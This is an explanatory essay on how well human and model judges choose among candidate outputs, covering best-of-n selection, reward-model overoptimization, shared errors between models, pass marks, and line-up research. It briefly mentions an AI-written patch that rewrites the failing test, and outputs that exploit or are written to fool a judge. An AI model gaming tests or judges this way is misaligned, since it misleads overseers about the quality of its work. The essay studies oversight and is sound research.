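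On other problems, the options made little difference because students could easily come up with candidates of their own. In one problem, 70 theatre tickets cost $50 in total, at $1 for adults and 50 cents for children, and the student has to find the number of children's tickets. Instead of writing equations, she can guess 40 and check: 30 adults pay $30 and 40 children pay $20, which makes $50. On three problems where the format made little difference, students used informal methods for 35% of their answers with options and 30% without, although Katz and colleagues had expected guessing and checking mainly when there were options to try. Skill at choosing an answer is likely to be close to skill at producing one when possible answers are easy to think of and quick to check.

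### Examiners' wrong answers and AI candidates

People who write tests plan the wrong answers in advance. For the debugging task, for example, Braun and colleagues started from three categories that cover most beginner mistakes, such as leaving out a component or getting one detail wrong. They chose two bugs from each category, and for the three-bug versions they picked bugs that would not interact. They knew how many bugs each program contained and where.

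Nobody plans the faults in a pool of AI-written patches. A patch may have several faults that affect one another, or its only fault may be an omission. Some faulty patches are easy to reject, but others look right and even pass automatic tests, like many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected.

On an ordinary multiple-choice test, a student whose answer isn't among the options knows she has made a mistake, because the examiner has included the right answer. An engineer who works out her own fix and finds nothing like it in a pool of AI-written patches can't conclude that she is wrong, because every patch may be wrong. Suppose she is right about 80 of 100 bugs, the pool contains a correct patch for 85% of bugs whether or not she is right, and a patch resembles her fix only when both are correct. She will then find no match for 32 bugs. She is wrong about 20 of these, but for the other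 12 she is right and every patch is wrong. If she treats the mismatch as a test taker would, she will abandon a correct fix in those 12 cases. The real number may be lower, since the bugs the AI fails to fix are probably also the ones she finds hardest.

Wrong options are also easier to eliminate in some AI pools than in others. Suppose the booking-site engineer has to choose between patch B and three patches like D, which only rewrites the test that exposed the bug. She will pick B almost every time, because she only needs to notice that changing a test doesn't repair the program. If the other three are like C, which fixes the emails but breaks the calendar export, she has to know what else uses the function they change. Her choice of B would look the same in both cases, so a record of her correct choices is hard to interpret without knowing how good the rejected patches were.

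## How good a judge best-of-n selection needs

Even a mediocre judge can noticeably improve the output of best-of-n sampling. The improvement depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ in quality, and the judge's validity ρ, the correlation between its scores and true quality. When quality and scores follow bell curves, a short formula gives the improvement from these three quantities.

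### The gain from choosing

Let σ be the standard deviation of quality among the candidates for one task. By the same straight-line rule that linked selection scores to production scores, candidates that score z standard deviations above average are on average ρ × σ × z better than a typical candidate. The remaining differences in quality are unrelated to the score, so choosing by score doesn't affect them on average.

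Best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest z. How high that is depends on n alone: it is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Therefore

expected gain over a random candidate = ρ × σ × E[max of n standard normals]

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this formula in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. They note that geneticists call it the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a herd or crop will improve when breeders breed only from the best.

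The same assumptions give the judge's accuracy on pairs. If we take two candidates at random, the difference between their scores also correlates at ρ with the difference between their qualities, and the judge is right when both differences have the same sign. The chance of that is

pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table shows gains in units of σ.

| Judge validity (ρ) | Pair accuracy | Gain, n = 2 | Gain, n = 4 | Gain, n = 16 |
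|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 |

A judge with ρ = 0.5 misranks one pair in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. Yet by choosing from 16 candidates it gains 0.88σ, not far below the 1.03σ that a perfect judge gains by choosing from four. If patches average 5 out of 10 for quality with a standard deviation of 2, the weak judge's picks will average 6.8 and the perfect judge's 7.1.

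Better output is therefore weak evidence of a good judge. An average of 6.8 could also come from a judge with ρ = 0.86 choosing from four patches, or from one with ρ = 0.33 choosing from 16 patches that vary 1.5 times as much. It could even come from picking at random, if the model that writes the patches had improved. To work out ρ from the gain, an employer would have to know n, σ and the average quality of all the patches, including those the judge rejected.

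Extra candidates make up for a weak judge only up to a point, because the expected maximum grows very slowly. Going from 8 candidates to 1,024 multiplies it by only 2.3. A judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about 32 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing from four, but more than 2,500 to match a perfect judge choosing from 16. Lee and colleagues trained a judge to predict which of two machine-learning programs will perform better before either is run. It chose correctly in 79.4% of pairs, while a general-purpose language model in earlier work chose correctly in 61.5%. By the formula, the weaker judge would need 907 candidates to match the stronger one choosing from eight. The two accuracy figures come from different test sets, so this comparison is only an illustration.

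### How well the formula predicts real selection

Reddy and Karmakar (2026) checked the formula by simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. With 20,000 trials for each combination of ρ and n, the average gain never differed from the prediction by more than 0.011σ. In a larger run with 100,000 trials per combination and up to 16,384 candidates, the largest difference was 0.007σ. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated scores followed bell curves, and a real judge's scores may not.

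The formula implies that a judge with validity ρ should achieve a fraction ρ of a perfect judge's gain, σ × E[max], whatever the number of candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, reports validity and gain for five language models that chose among four responses to each of about 500 user prompts. Their correlations with the reference scores were .70, .47, .42, .27 and .23, and they achieved 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the possible gain. The match is close, but it comes from only five judges and one set of prompts, and the reference scores only approximate quality.

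Those correlations are among responses to the same prompt, and a correlation across all prompts can be much higher. Suppose a judge gives 9 to every patch for an easy bug and 3 to every patch for a hard one. If patches for easy bugs are better, its scores will correlate well with quality overall, but it can't choose between two patches for the same bug. Landesberg found a milder version of this problem in a larger test with 5,000 prompts. The judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of .47 across all responses but only .27 within prompts, and it achieved 21% of the possible gain. Its top-scored response was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

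The judge was weak partly because its scores were coarse. It used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of the pairs, which left many choices to chance. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible gain on pairs where separate scores had achieved 21%. In a stricter test with four candidates, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

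The choice of candidates mattered even more. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the correlation across all responses rose from .47 to .82 and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge had not become any better at telling good responses apart.

A judge's accuracy on pairs can also overstate how often it will find the one correct candidate in a larger pool. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on the work of research agents and found that they were less accurate at picking a verified run over four to seven flawed alternatives than over just one. Some drop is unavoidable, because the correct run has to outscore every alternative in the pool.

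### Three reasons for a wrong choice

The formula treats quality as a matter of degree, but a program often either works or doesn't. When best-of-n returns a program that doesn't work, the judge may not be to blame, because the pool may contain no correct candidate. If it does contain one, the judge's evidence may not distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones, or the judge may combine useful evidence badly.

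*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measured how often each of these happens, as part of a study of whether a small or compressed model that makes many attempts can replace a large model that makes one. For each programming task, a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote up to 500 programs and a set of tests. A selection rule called CodeT then chose a program by looking for groups of programs that behaved alike on those tests.

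No rule that uses only test results can distinguish two programs that pass and fail the same tests. In the booking example, if the tests check email reminders in January and July but never open the calendar export, patch B will get the same results as patch C, which breaks the export. Galanti and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal rule that always picks the best group of programs with identical results but can't see differences within a group. The gap between this score and coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, is the loss from uninformative tests. CodeT's further shortfall from the ideal rule comes from combining the results badly, for instance by trusting a test that is itself wrong.

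The table shows what happened with 500 programs per task on four sets of programming problems.

| Outcome (% of tasks) | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program chosen | 84.1 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 26.3 |
| Test results combined badly | 4.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Tests could not tell programs apart | 5.4 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 8.9 |
| No correct program in the pool | 6.1 | 9.3 | 19.7 | 57.1 |

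Final accuracy on LiveCodeBench was less than half of that on BigCodeBench, mostly because coverage was lower. On tasks where the pool contained a correct program, CodeT chose one 61% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 68% on BigCodeBench. Evaluators should therefore compare a judge's results with the coverage of its pool before crediting or blaming the judge, though a judge may also rank candidates worse when correct ones are rare.

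Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. On BigCodeBench, the greatest need is for more informative tests. With 50 programs per task, coverage was 76.9%, but selection accuracy was 67.8% with tests supplied with the benchmark and 56.2% with tests the model wrote itself. But when Galanti and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write the tests instead of the 7-billion one, accuracy changed by only 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. They suspect that the larger model's tests also leave out the behaviour that would expose the wrong programs.

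Making 50 attempts per task let a small model match a larger one's coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, on BigCodeBench but not on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, a model with 3 billion parameters got 41.3% of tasks right on its first attempt and one with 32 billion got 56.6%, but both reached about 75.5% coverage. The larger model was mainly more reliable on tasks that both could solve. On LiveCodeBench, coverage rose to 30.3% for the small model and 42.9% for the large one, so even a perfect judge of the small model's programs could not have matched the large model's coverage.

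### When more candidates make the choice worse

According to the formula, adding candidates always helps if ρ is above zero. In practice it can do harm, because a larger pool gives the judge more chances to badly overrate an output.

A judge might rank patches perfectly except that one patch in 100, regardless of its quality, contains something that earns it the highest possible score. This judge would still rank about 99% of pairs correctly. A pool of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one such patch, and the expected gain is about 1.5σ. In a pool of 256, the chance rises to 92% and the expected gain falls to about 0.2σ.

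Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those for best-of-n, and scored the chosen outputs with the gold model. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, even while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization. The gold score followed the curve

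gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model normally writes, and α and β are constants estimated for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were four times β, the best number of candidates would be about 150. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data with up to 1,000 candidates and used it to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better gold scores.

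They also noted that normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if the score exaggerates it. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the type of error affects best-of-n when quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, best-of-n keeps improving towards that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, which are huge more often still, it eventually returns to the quality of a random pick.

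A single extreme score shows why. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and a patch scores 30. It could be a perfect patch with an error of 20 or a worthless one with an error of 30. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, an error of 20 is about 22,000 times as likely as an error of 30, so the patch is probably good. If the likelihood of a large error is instead inversely proportional to the cube of its size, the smaller error is only 3.4 times as likely. Under the same assumption, the ratio for a patch that scores 300 is 1.1, so the score gives almost no information about quality.

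Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. The highest scores then go mostly to bad outputs that the judge happened to overrate, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, this kind of error caused a decline even though the judge had a rank accuracy of 83%. Rank accuracy is an average over all pairs of outputs, so it is a poor measure of how well the judge scores the few at the top. Best-of-64 picks from the judge's top 1% of scores about half the time.

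Such failures seem to be uncommon in real pools of moderate size. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses had a smaller share of correct answers than the whole pool. With three of those reward models, picking the top-scoring program was less accurate than picking at random as soon as there was more than one to choose from, and with 32 programs it was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate. One of the three, Nemotron-340B, was very large. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted which combinations would fail almost as well as a measure that looks only at the top scores, so low accuracy on pairs is still a useful warning sign.

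Reddy and Karmakar studied language models as judges of code, using real tests to determine which programs worked. They divided the average quality of the judge's picks by that of a perfect judge's picks. As the number of candidates rose from two to 32, this ratio fell from .84 to .73 for a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from .86 to .82 for a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a drop that could be due to chance. The formula's numbers were also inaccurate here. One judge's scores had a correlation of just .12 with quality, but its picks from 32 candidates were 74% as good as a perfect judge's. This is partly because the ratio compares total quality rather than improvement, so even random picks would score fairly well. Selection also depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that gives many programs nearly the same high score can have a low correlation and still rank a good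 one first. In an artificial programming task, the formula erred in the other direction. A judge with a correlation of about .50 achieved only .32 of a perfect judge's result when choosing from 4,096 programs.

A judge can overrate code that wasn't written to deceive it. Reddy and Karmakar searched ordinary pools of 32 programs for the one whose score most exceeded its test results, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average excess was 0.53 for the weaker judge. When they told a model to write subtly wrong code, the judge scored the results 0.21 too low on average, mostly because the code turned out to be right. The 0.53 shows how much a judge can overrate a program in an ordinary pool, but it is an upper limit on the harm because best-of-n picks the program with the highest score, which may not be the most overrated one.

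Even without a decline, selection makes the winner's score too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that if all candidates were equally good and the judge's errors were normally distributed, the winner's score would be too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the error with 10 candidates and by 2.25 with 50. This matters when someone uses the same score to decide whether to accept the winner. For example, if patches average 5 in quality with a standard deviation of 2, and a good judge (ρ = 0.8) gives scores that are right on average, the top-scored patch out of 16 will have an average score of 9.4 but an average quality of 7.8. If merging requires 8, the typical winner's score easily meets the threshold although its quality falls slightly short. With only two patches, the score would be too high by 0.5 instead of 1.6.

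More training data lets a reward model support more selection, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 preference labels. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, so going from 3,000 labels to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. Their theory also implies that n shouldn't grow much beyond the number of labels relevant to the task, because further selection mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

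A developer can also limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find the number of candidates at which accuracy peaked, then tested that limit on the other half. In the six combinations where the top scores were misleading, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 candidates. To set the limit, they needed to know which answers were correct, and they could not have learned that from the reward model's scores.

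## Choosing the best when every candidate is flawed

A judge can reliably find the best candidate in a pool and still be unable to tell that none is good enough to use, because a comparison leaves out whatever the candidates have in common.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose we write the quality of candidate i as

q_i = c + u_i

where c is the part of quality that all the candidates for a task share and u_i is the part that belongs to candidate i alone. The difference between two candidates is q_i − q_j = u_i − u_j, so c cancels. An acceptance decision depends on whether c + u_i reaches the required standard, and there c matters as much as u_i.

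In an earlier example, patches A to D had qualities of 3, 6, 4 and 1, and merging required 8. We can treat their average, 3.5, as the shared part, and B is 2.5 points above it. If all four patches were three points better, B would score 9 and deserve to be merged, but the differences between the patches would stay the same. A judge that sees only the differences will pick B in both cases and won't know in which case to merge it.

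Now suppose that in 30% of tasks, all four patches contain the same security hole. On the booking site, customers might be able to open other people's appointments by changing a number in the reminder link. A judge who always picks the best patch has a perfect record at selection but still ships the hole in all of those tasks. Generating 16 patches instead of four won't help if all 16 have the same hole.

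If each patch instead had an independent 30% chance of containing the hole, all four would have it in only 0.8% of tasks. The same judge would ship the hole only in those tasks, as long as the hole outweighs any other difference between patches. In both cases, 30% of individual patches contain the hole, so the failure rate of single outputs doesn't show how much selection can help.

Reward models trained on preference labels have this blind spot because the usual training method assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* notes that adding a constant to every reward therefore changes none of the predictions. The paper gives labellers an "outside option" of rejecting every output, which fixes the constant because a reward of zero then means that an output is exactly as good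 as rejecting everything.

Part of a judge's error can also be the same for every candidate. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight model judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The judges tended to give higher scores in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in English or Italian. This barely affected comparisons, because both responses in a pair were in the same language, and accuracy on pairs was often above 90%. But when the researchers applied one pass mark to all languages, acceptance rates differed by more than 40 percentage points in the worst case. One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

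### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, has separate measures for how well a judge can tell good from bad and how readily the judge says yes. It represents the judge's impression of each patch's quality as a number. Good patches receive higher numbers on average, but the bell curves for good and bad patches overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of either curve. The criterion is the impression a patch must exceed for the judge to accept it.

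A judge choosing between one good patch and one bad one picks the one that makes the better impression. The chance of being right is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When the judge sees only one patch and has a criterion halfway between the average impressions of good and bad patches, the chance of a correct yes or no is Φ(d′/2). At d′ = 1, the chance is 76% for choosing between two patches and 69% for judging one. Choosing is easier because the judge has two impressions to go on instead of one.

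The table shows what happens at d′ = 1 if the criterion moves one standard deviation down or up from the halfway point.

| Criterion | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Correct choices between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 69% | 76% |
| Halfway | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Strict | 31% | 7% | 76% |

The last column never changes because a judge doesn't need a criterion to pick the higher of two impressions. No number of forced choices can show whether a judge would accept 7% or 69% of bad patches.

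Forced choices provide some information about how well a judge would decide which patches to accept. If a judge chooses correctly 76% of the time, d′ is about 1, and the judge can get at most 69% of acceptance decisions right when half of the patches are good. But this limit assumes that the judge uses the same evidence in both tasks. Someone who can tell that patch C breaks the calendar export may well be able to spot a security hole in all four patches. Choosing between the patches doesn't test whether they can spot the hole, because a flaw shared by all four gives no reason to prefer one.

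Selecting first also makes a bad patch more likely to pass. A judge with d′ = 1 and a halfway criterion accepts 31% of bad patches when they arrive one at a time. If the judge picks the most impressive of four bad patches and applies the same criterion to it, the chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.69⁴, or 77%, assuming the four impressions are independent. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* measured this effect on 1,000 prompts in its small simulation with film reviews. As the number of candidates rose from one to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210.

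Its remedy is to raise the pass mark as the pool grows, so that the best of n bad candidates passes no more often than a single bad candidate would. The system generated candidates in two batches of 16, stopping early if one passed, and accepted 63 unacceptable texts instead of 210, with only a small loss of average quality. The loss can be larger for a weak judge. With d′ = 1 and four candidates, the pass mark would have to rise by about 0.85 standard deviations, and a typical good patch would then pass only 36% of the time instead of 69%.

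### Line-ups without the culprit

Psychologists have studied the same problem in police line-ups, where a witness looks for the culprit among several people. If the police have the wrong suspect, everyone in the line-up is innocent, and the witness should pick nobody.

In an experiment described in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998), the psychologist Gary Wells staged a crime in front of 200 people to test whether witnesses do this. Half of them saw six photographs that included the culprit. The other half saw the same line-up with his photograph removed and not replaced. Wells warned all of them that the culprit might not be there.

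| Witness picked | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54% | – |
| An innocent person | 25% | 68% |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% |

When the lineup included the culprit, 54% of witnesses identified him and 21% picked nobody. If the witnesses who identified him would have accepted only him, about 75% of the group shown the lineup without him should have picked nobody, but only 32% did. One innocent man's share of the choices rose from 13% to 38%. With about 100 witnesses in each group, the increase from 21% to 32% could be due to chance, but the gap between 32% and 75% is far too large to be.

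Wells and colleagues concluded that witnesses rely heavily on relative judgement, which means picking whoever in the line-up looks most like the culprit. They also described a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine that used line-ups without the culprit. In it, 78% of witnesses picked someone when they believed the culprit was present and had no option to reject the line-up, compared with 33% when they were warned that he might be absent and given an explicit option to pick nobody.

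Later researchers have questioned this explanation. *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy* points out that witnesses reject ordinary line-ups about half of the time, which they would almost never do if they simply picked the best match. They must therefore be using some criterion. One of its experiments compared ordinary line-ups with ones that show one face at a time and require a yes or no to each, which should make comparison harder. Witnesses picked fewer innocent people when they saw one face at a time, but when the researchers removed the target, choices shifted to the remaining faces at the same rate in both kinds of line-up. Meissner, Tredoux and colleagues also attributed the effect of showing one face at a time to a shift in the criterion, so witnesses may become more cautious without becoming better at telling the culprit from other people.

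A lenient criterion could produce Wells's result without any relative judgement, because a witness who accepts any fairly familiar face will often pick the second-best match when the best is missing. Under either explanation, how often witnesses identify a culprit who is in the line-up is a poor guide to how often they reject a line-up that doesn't include him.

Real witnesses make this mistake too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* reports combined results from 11 field studies covering 6,734 line-ups. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41% of them, nobody in 35% and a person known to be innocent in 24%. So at least 37% of the people they picked were innocent, and possibly more, because some of the suspects may have been innocent too.

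Wells also tried showing witnesses a line-up with no suspect in it before the real one. Those who picked no one from the first line-up were far less likely to make a false identification in the second. Testing overseers with pools that contain only flawed outputs is based on the same reasoning.

### "None of the above"

Colloff, Wade and Strange compare a witness at a line-up to a student who picks the option that looks most like the right answer. Test writers can make this strategy fail by leaving out the right answer and adding "none of the above". In a 2014 study by DiBattista and colleagues, average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

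One reason may be that students often recognise an answer without being able to recall it. *Manipulations of choice familiarity in multiple choice testing* argues that when the right answer is listed, it may be the only familiar option, so students can pick it by familiarity alone. When it is missing, they have to reject every option, which usually takes firmer knowledge. Even then, a correct "none of the above" doesn't show that the student could supply the right answer.

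*Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* compared three versions of a test taken by 128 students and found that using "none of the above" as an option made the test harder without significantly changing its reliability or how well its questions separated strong students from weak ones. Similarly, when people take a written test instead of a multiple-choice one, everyone's score can drop while their ranking stays roughly the same. The people in a group who are best at picking the best candidate may also be the best at rejecting a set of bad ones, but still not be good enough at it.

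Language models can reject a list when its options are obviously wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists and added "none of the above". Models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the remaining choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. When the remaining choices were the question's original wrong answers, models picked it 79% to 88% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 7% to 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Without "none of the above", the models' average confidence in their answers was still between 74% and 87% on the legal questions and on another set about choosing software tools. High confidence in the chosen answer therefore doesn't show that the list contained a correct one.

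### Scores and comparisons from model judges

A model judge that scores each output separately could in principle reject a whole pool, but its pass mark may be too high or too low. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In one method, the model scored each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

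Both methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of .42 and .41 against human reviewers' scores. But when Huang and Zhou set the pass mark at 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo method rejected 66.4%. Direct scoring gave 97% of all papers a score between 6 and 8.

Huang and Zhou traced this apparent advantage of comparisons to the pass mark. Using all 11,513 scored submissions, they reset each method's pass mark so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, the true share below the standard. Direct scoring then agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did, though both agreed poorly. Rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than using any method with its original pass mark. They could set the new pass marks only because they knew how many papers deserved rejection.

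The Elo method's comparisons did not provide a better standard either. Huang and Zhou rescaled its ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10, which guarantees that some papers fail and some pass. Even if every paper in the pool were terrible, the best would still get a 10.

Comparisons can also produce a winner when the candidates barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges scored pairs of responses on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were just 0.19 and 0.36 points. The same judges still named winners when asked to compare the responses, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, they often changed their choice when asked again. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that superficial features a judge favours reversed about 35% of its comparisons but only 9% of its verdicts based on separate scores.

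Separate scoring has weaknesses too. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), responses written to fool a judge succeed more easily when the judge scores each response separately. Separate scores can also tie, as they often did for Landesberg's judge, leaving no winner. A developer could use comparisons to pick the winner and a separately calibrated score to decide whether to accept it, but would need examples of acceptable and unacceptable work to set the pass mark.

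### Pools with few correct answers

Judges may also become worse at selection itself when good candidates are rare. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 15,336 multiple-choice questions repeatedly, explaining its reasoning each time. A model judge then ranked samples of these answers. The researchers measured how often the judge ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question, where chance would be 50%.

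The judge did better on questions that the answering model got right more often. The judge ranked correct answers below incorrect ones more than half the time on questions where correct answers were rarest. Its accuracy was halfway between chance and its highest fitted level when about 15% of the model's answers to a question were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, this halfway point was 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

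Ji and colleagues showed the judge exactly two correct and six incorrect answers for each of 12,184 questions. Its accuracy still rose with the share of correct answers in the full set, with a halfway point of about 12%, so the number of correct answers it saw can't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that when a model usually gets a question wrong, its wrong reasoning is also harder to tell from its right reasoning. Mistakes in the answer key might also contribute, since a question with a wrong key would appear to have very few correct answers.

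The pattern also depends on which model wrote the answers. The same judge averaged 85% accuracy in ranking each of two sets of answers from another model, Mimo v2.5. When Mimo had answered without extended reasoning, the judge's accuracy barely changed with the share of correct answers, but when Mimo had used extended reasoning, accuracy rose steeply with that share. An average can therefore hide a group of questions on which the judge prefers wrong answers. The measure also leaves out pools with no correct answer, because it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one.

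### Errors that models share

Collecting candidates from several models may not prevent shared errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

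Even a very large pool of answers can contain no correct one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, and that 18 models all failed the same 7.9% of programming problems. A judge that picks one of the models' answers can't be right on those problems. The rates are rough because the models all failed only 17 mathematics problems and five programming problems. They also include problems on which the models gave different wrong answers.

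The question format greatly affected how often all the models were wrong. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of those questions without options, there were ten that none of them got right. With dozens of models, at least one will often pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests make pools with no correct answer look rarer than they would be in open-ended work.

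Judges share errors, so adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of .21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. These ten are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built to make decisions.

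Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often two judges will both accept the same false claim:

rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim 1% of the time. This rises to 3.3% at r = .26 and 4.2% at r = .36.

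Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, the first for pairs of models from the same family and the second for pairs from different families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Choosing more accurate judges would often reduce shared errors more than choosing judges from different families.

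Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the dataset, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models accepted in their written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and the check missed the shared error.

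## Whether a judge must be able to do the work

An engineer who works out her own fix before reading the four booking-site patches is more likely to notice that they all leave the text messages broken, because a complete fix would include the text messages. This is one reason to believe that people who can produce work can also oversee it. That premise fails if skilled producers often miss errors in other people's work. Some people may oversee work well without being able to do it.

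### Experts who do not practise

Editors improve novels they could not have written, and coaches correct runners who are faster than they ever were. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) helps explain how by distinguishing contributory from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to a field, for instance by building its instruments or doing its calculations. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and ways of thinking, which a person can have without practising in it.

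The sociologist Harry Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves when he tested his own interactional expertise. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes the test. A physicist emailed the same seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose wrongly. In a related experiment, blind people, who talk with sighted people all their lives, passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

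Collins argues that managers of large scientific projects rely on this kind of expertise when they choose between technologies, and that peer reviewers do too, since they have rarely done exactly the kind of work they review. The committees he observed discussed the results of other people's calculations and experiments but did none themselves.

His test shows that he could answer questions as a physicist would, which is different from finding a mistake in a physicist's work. It also excluded mathematical questions, and some mistakes are visible only in the mathematics. A committee that discusses reported results depends on someone else having checked them. On the booking site, a manager with interactional expertise might well ask the right question, which is whether the text messages use the same calculation as the emails, but someone has to read the code to answer it.

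This expertise also takes a long time to acquire, and the learner needs practitioners to talk to. Collins points out that if nobody played tennis, there would be no language of tennis for a non-player to learn. A newcomer to a team whose members only choose among AI-written patches may have few practitioners to learn from.

### People who can do the task as judges

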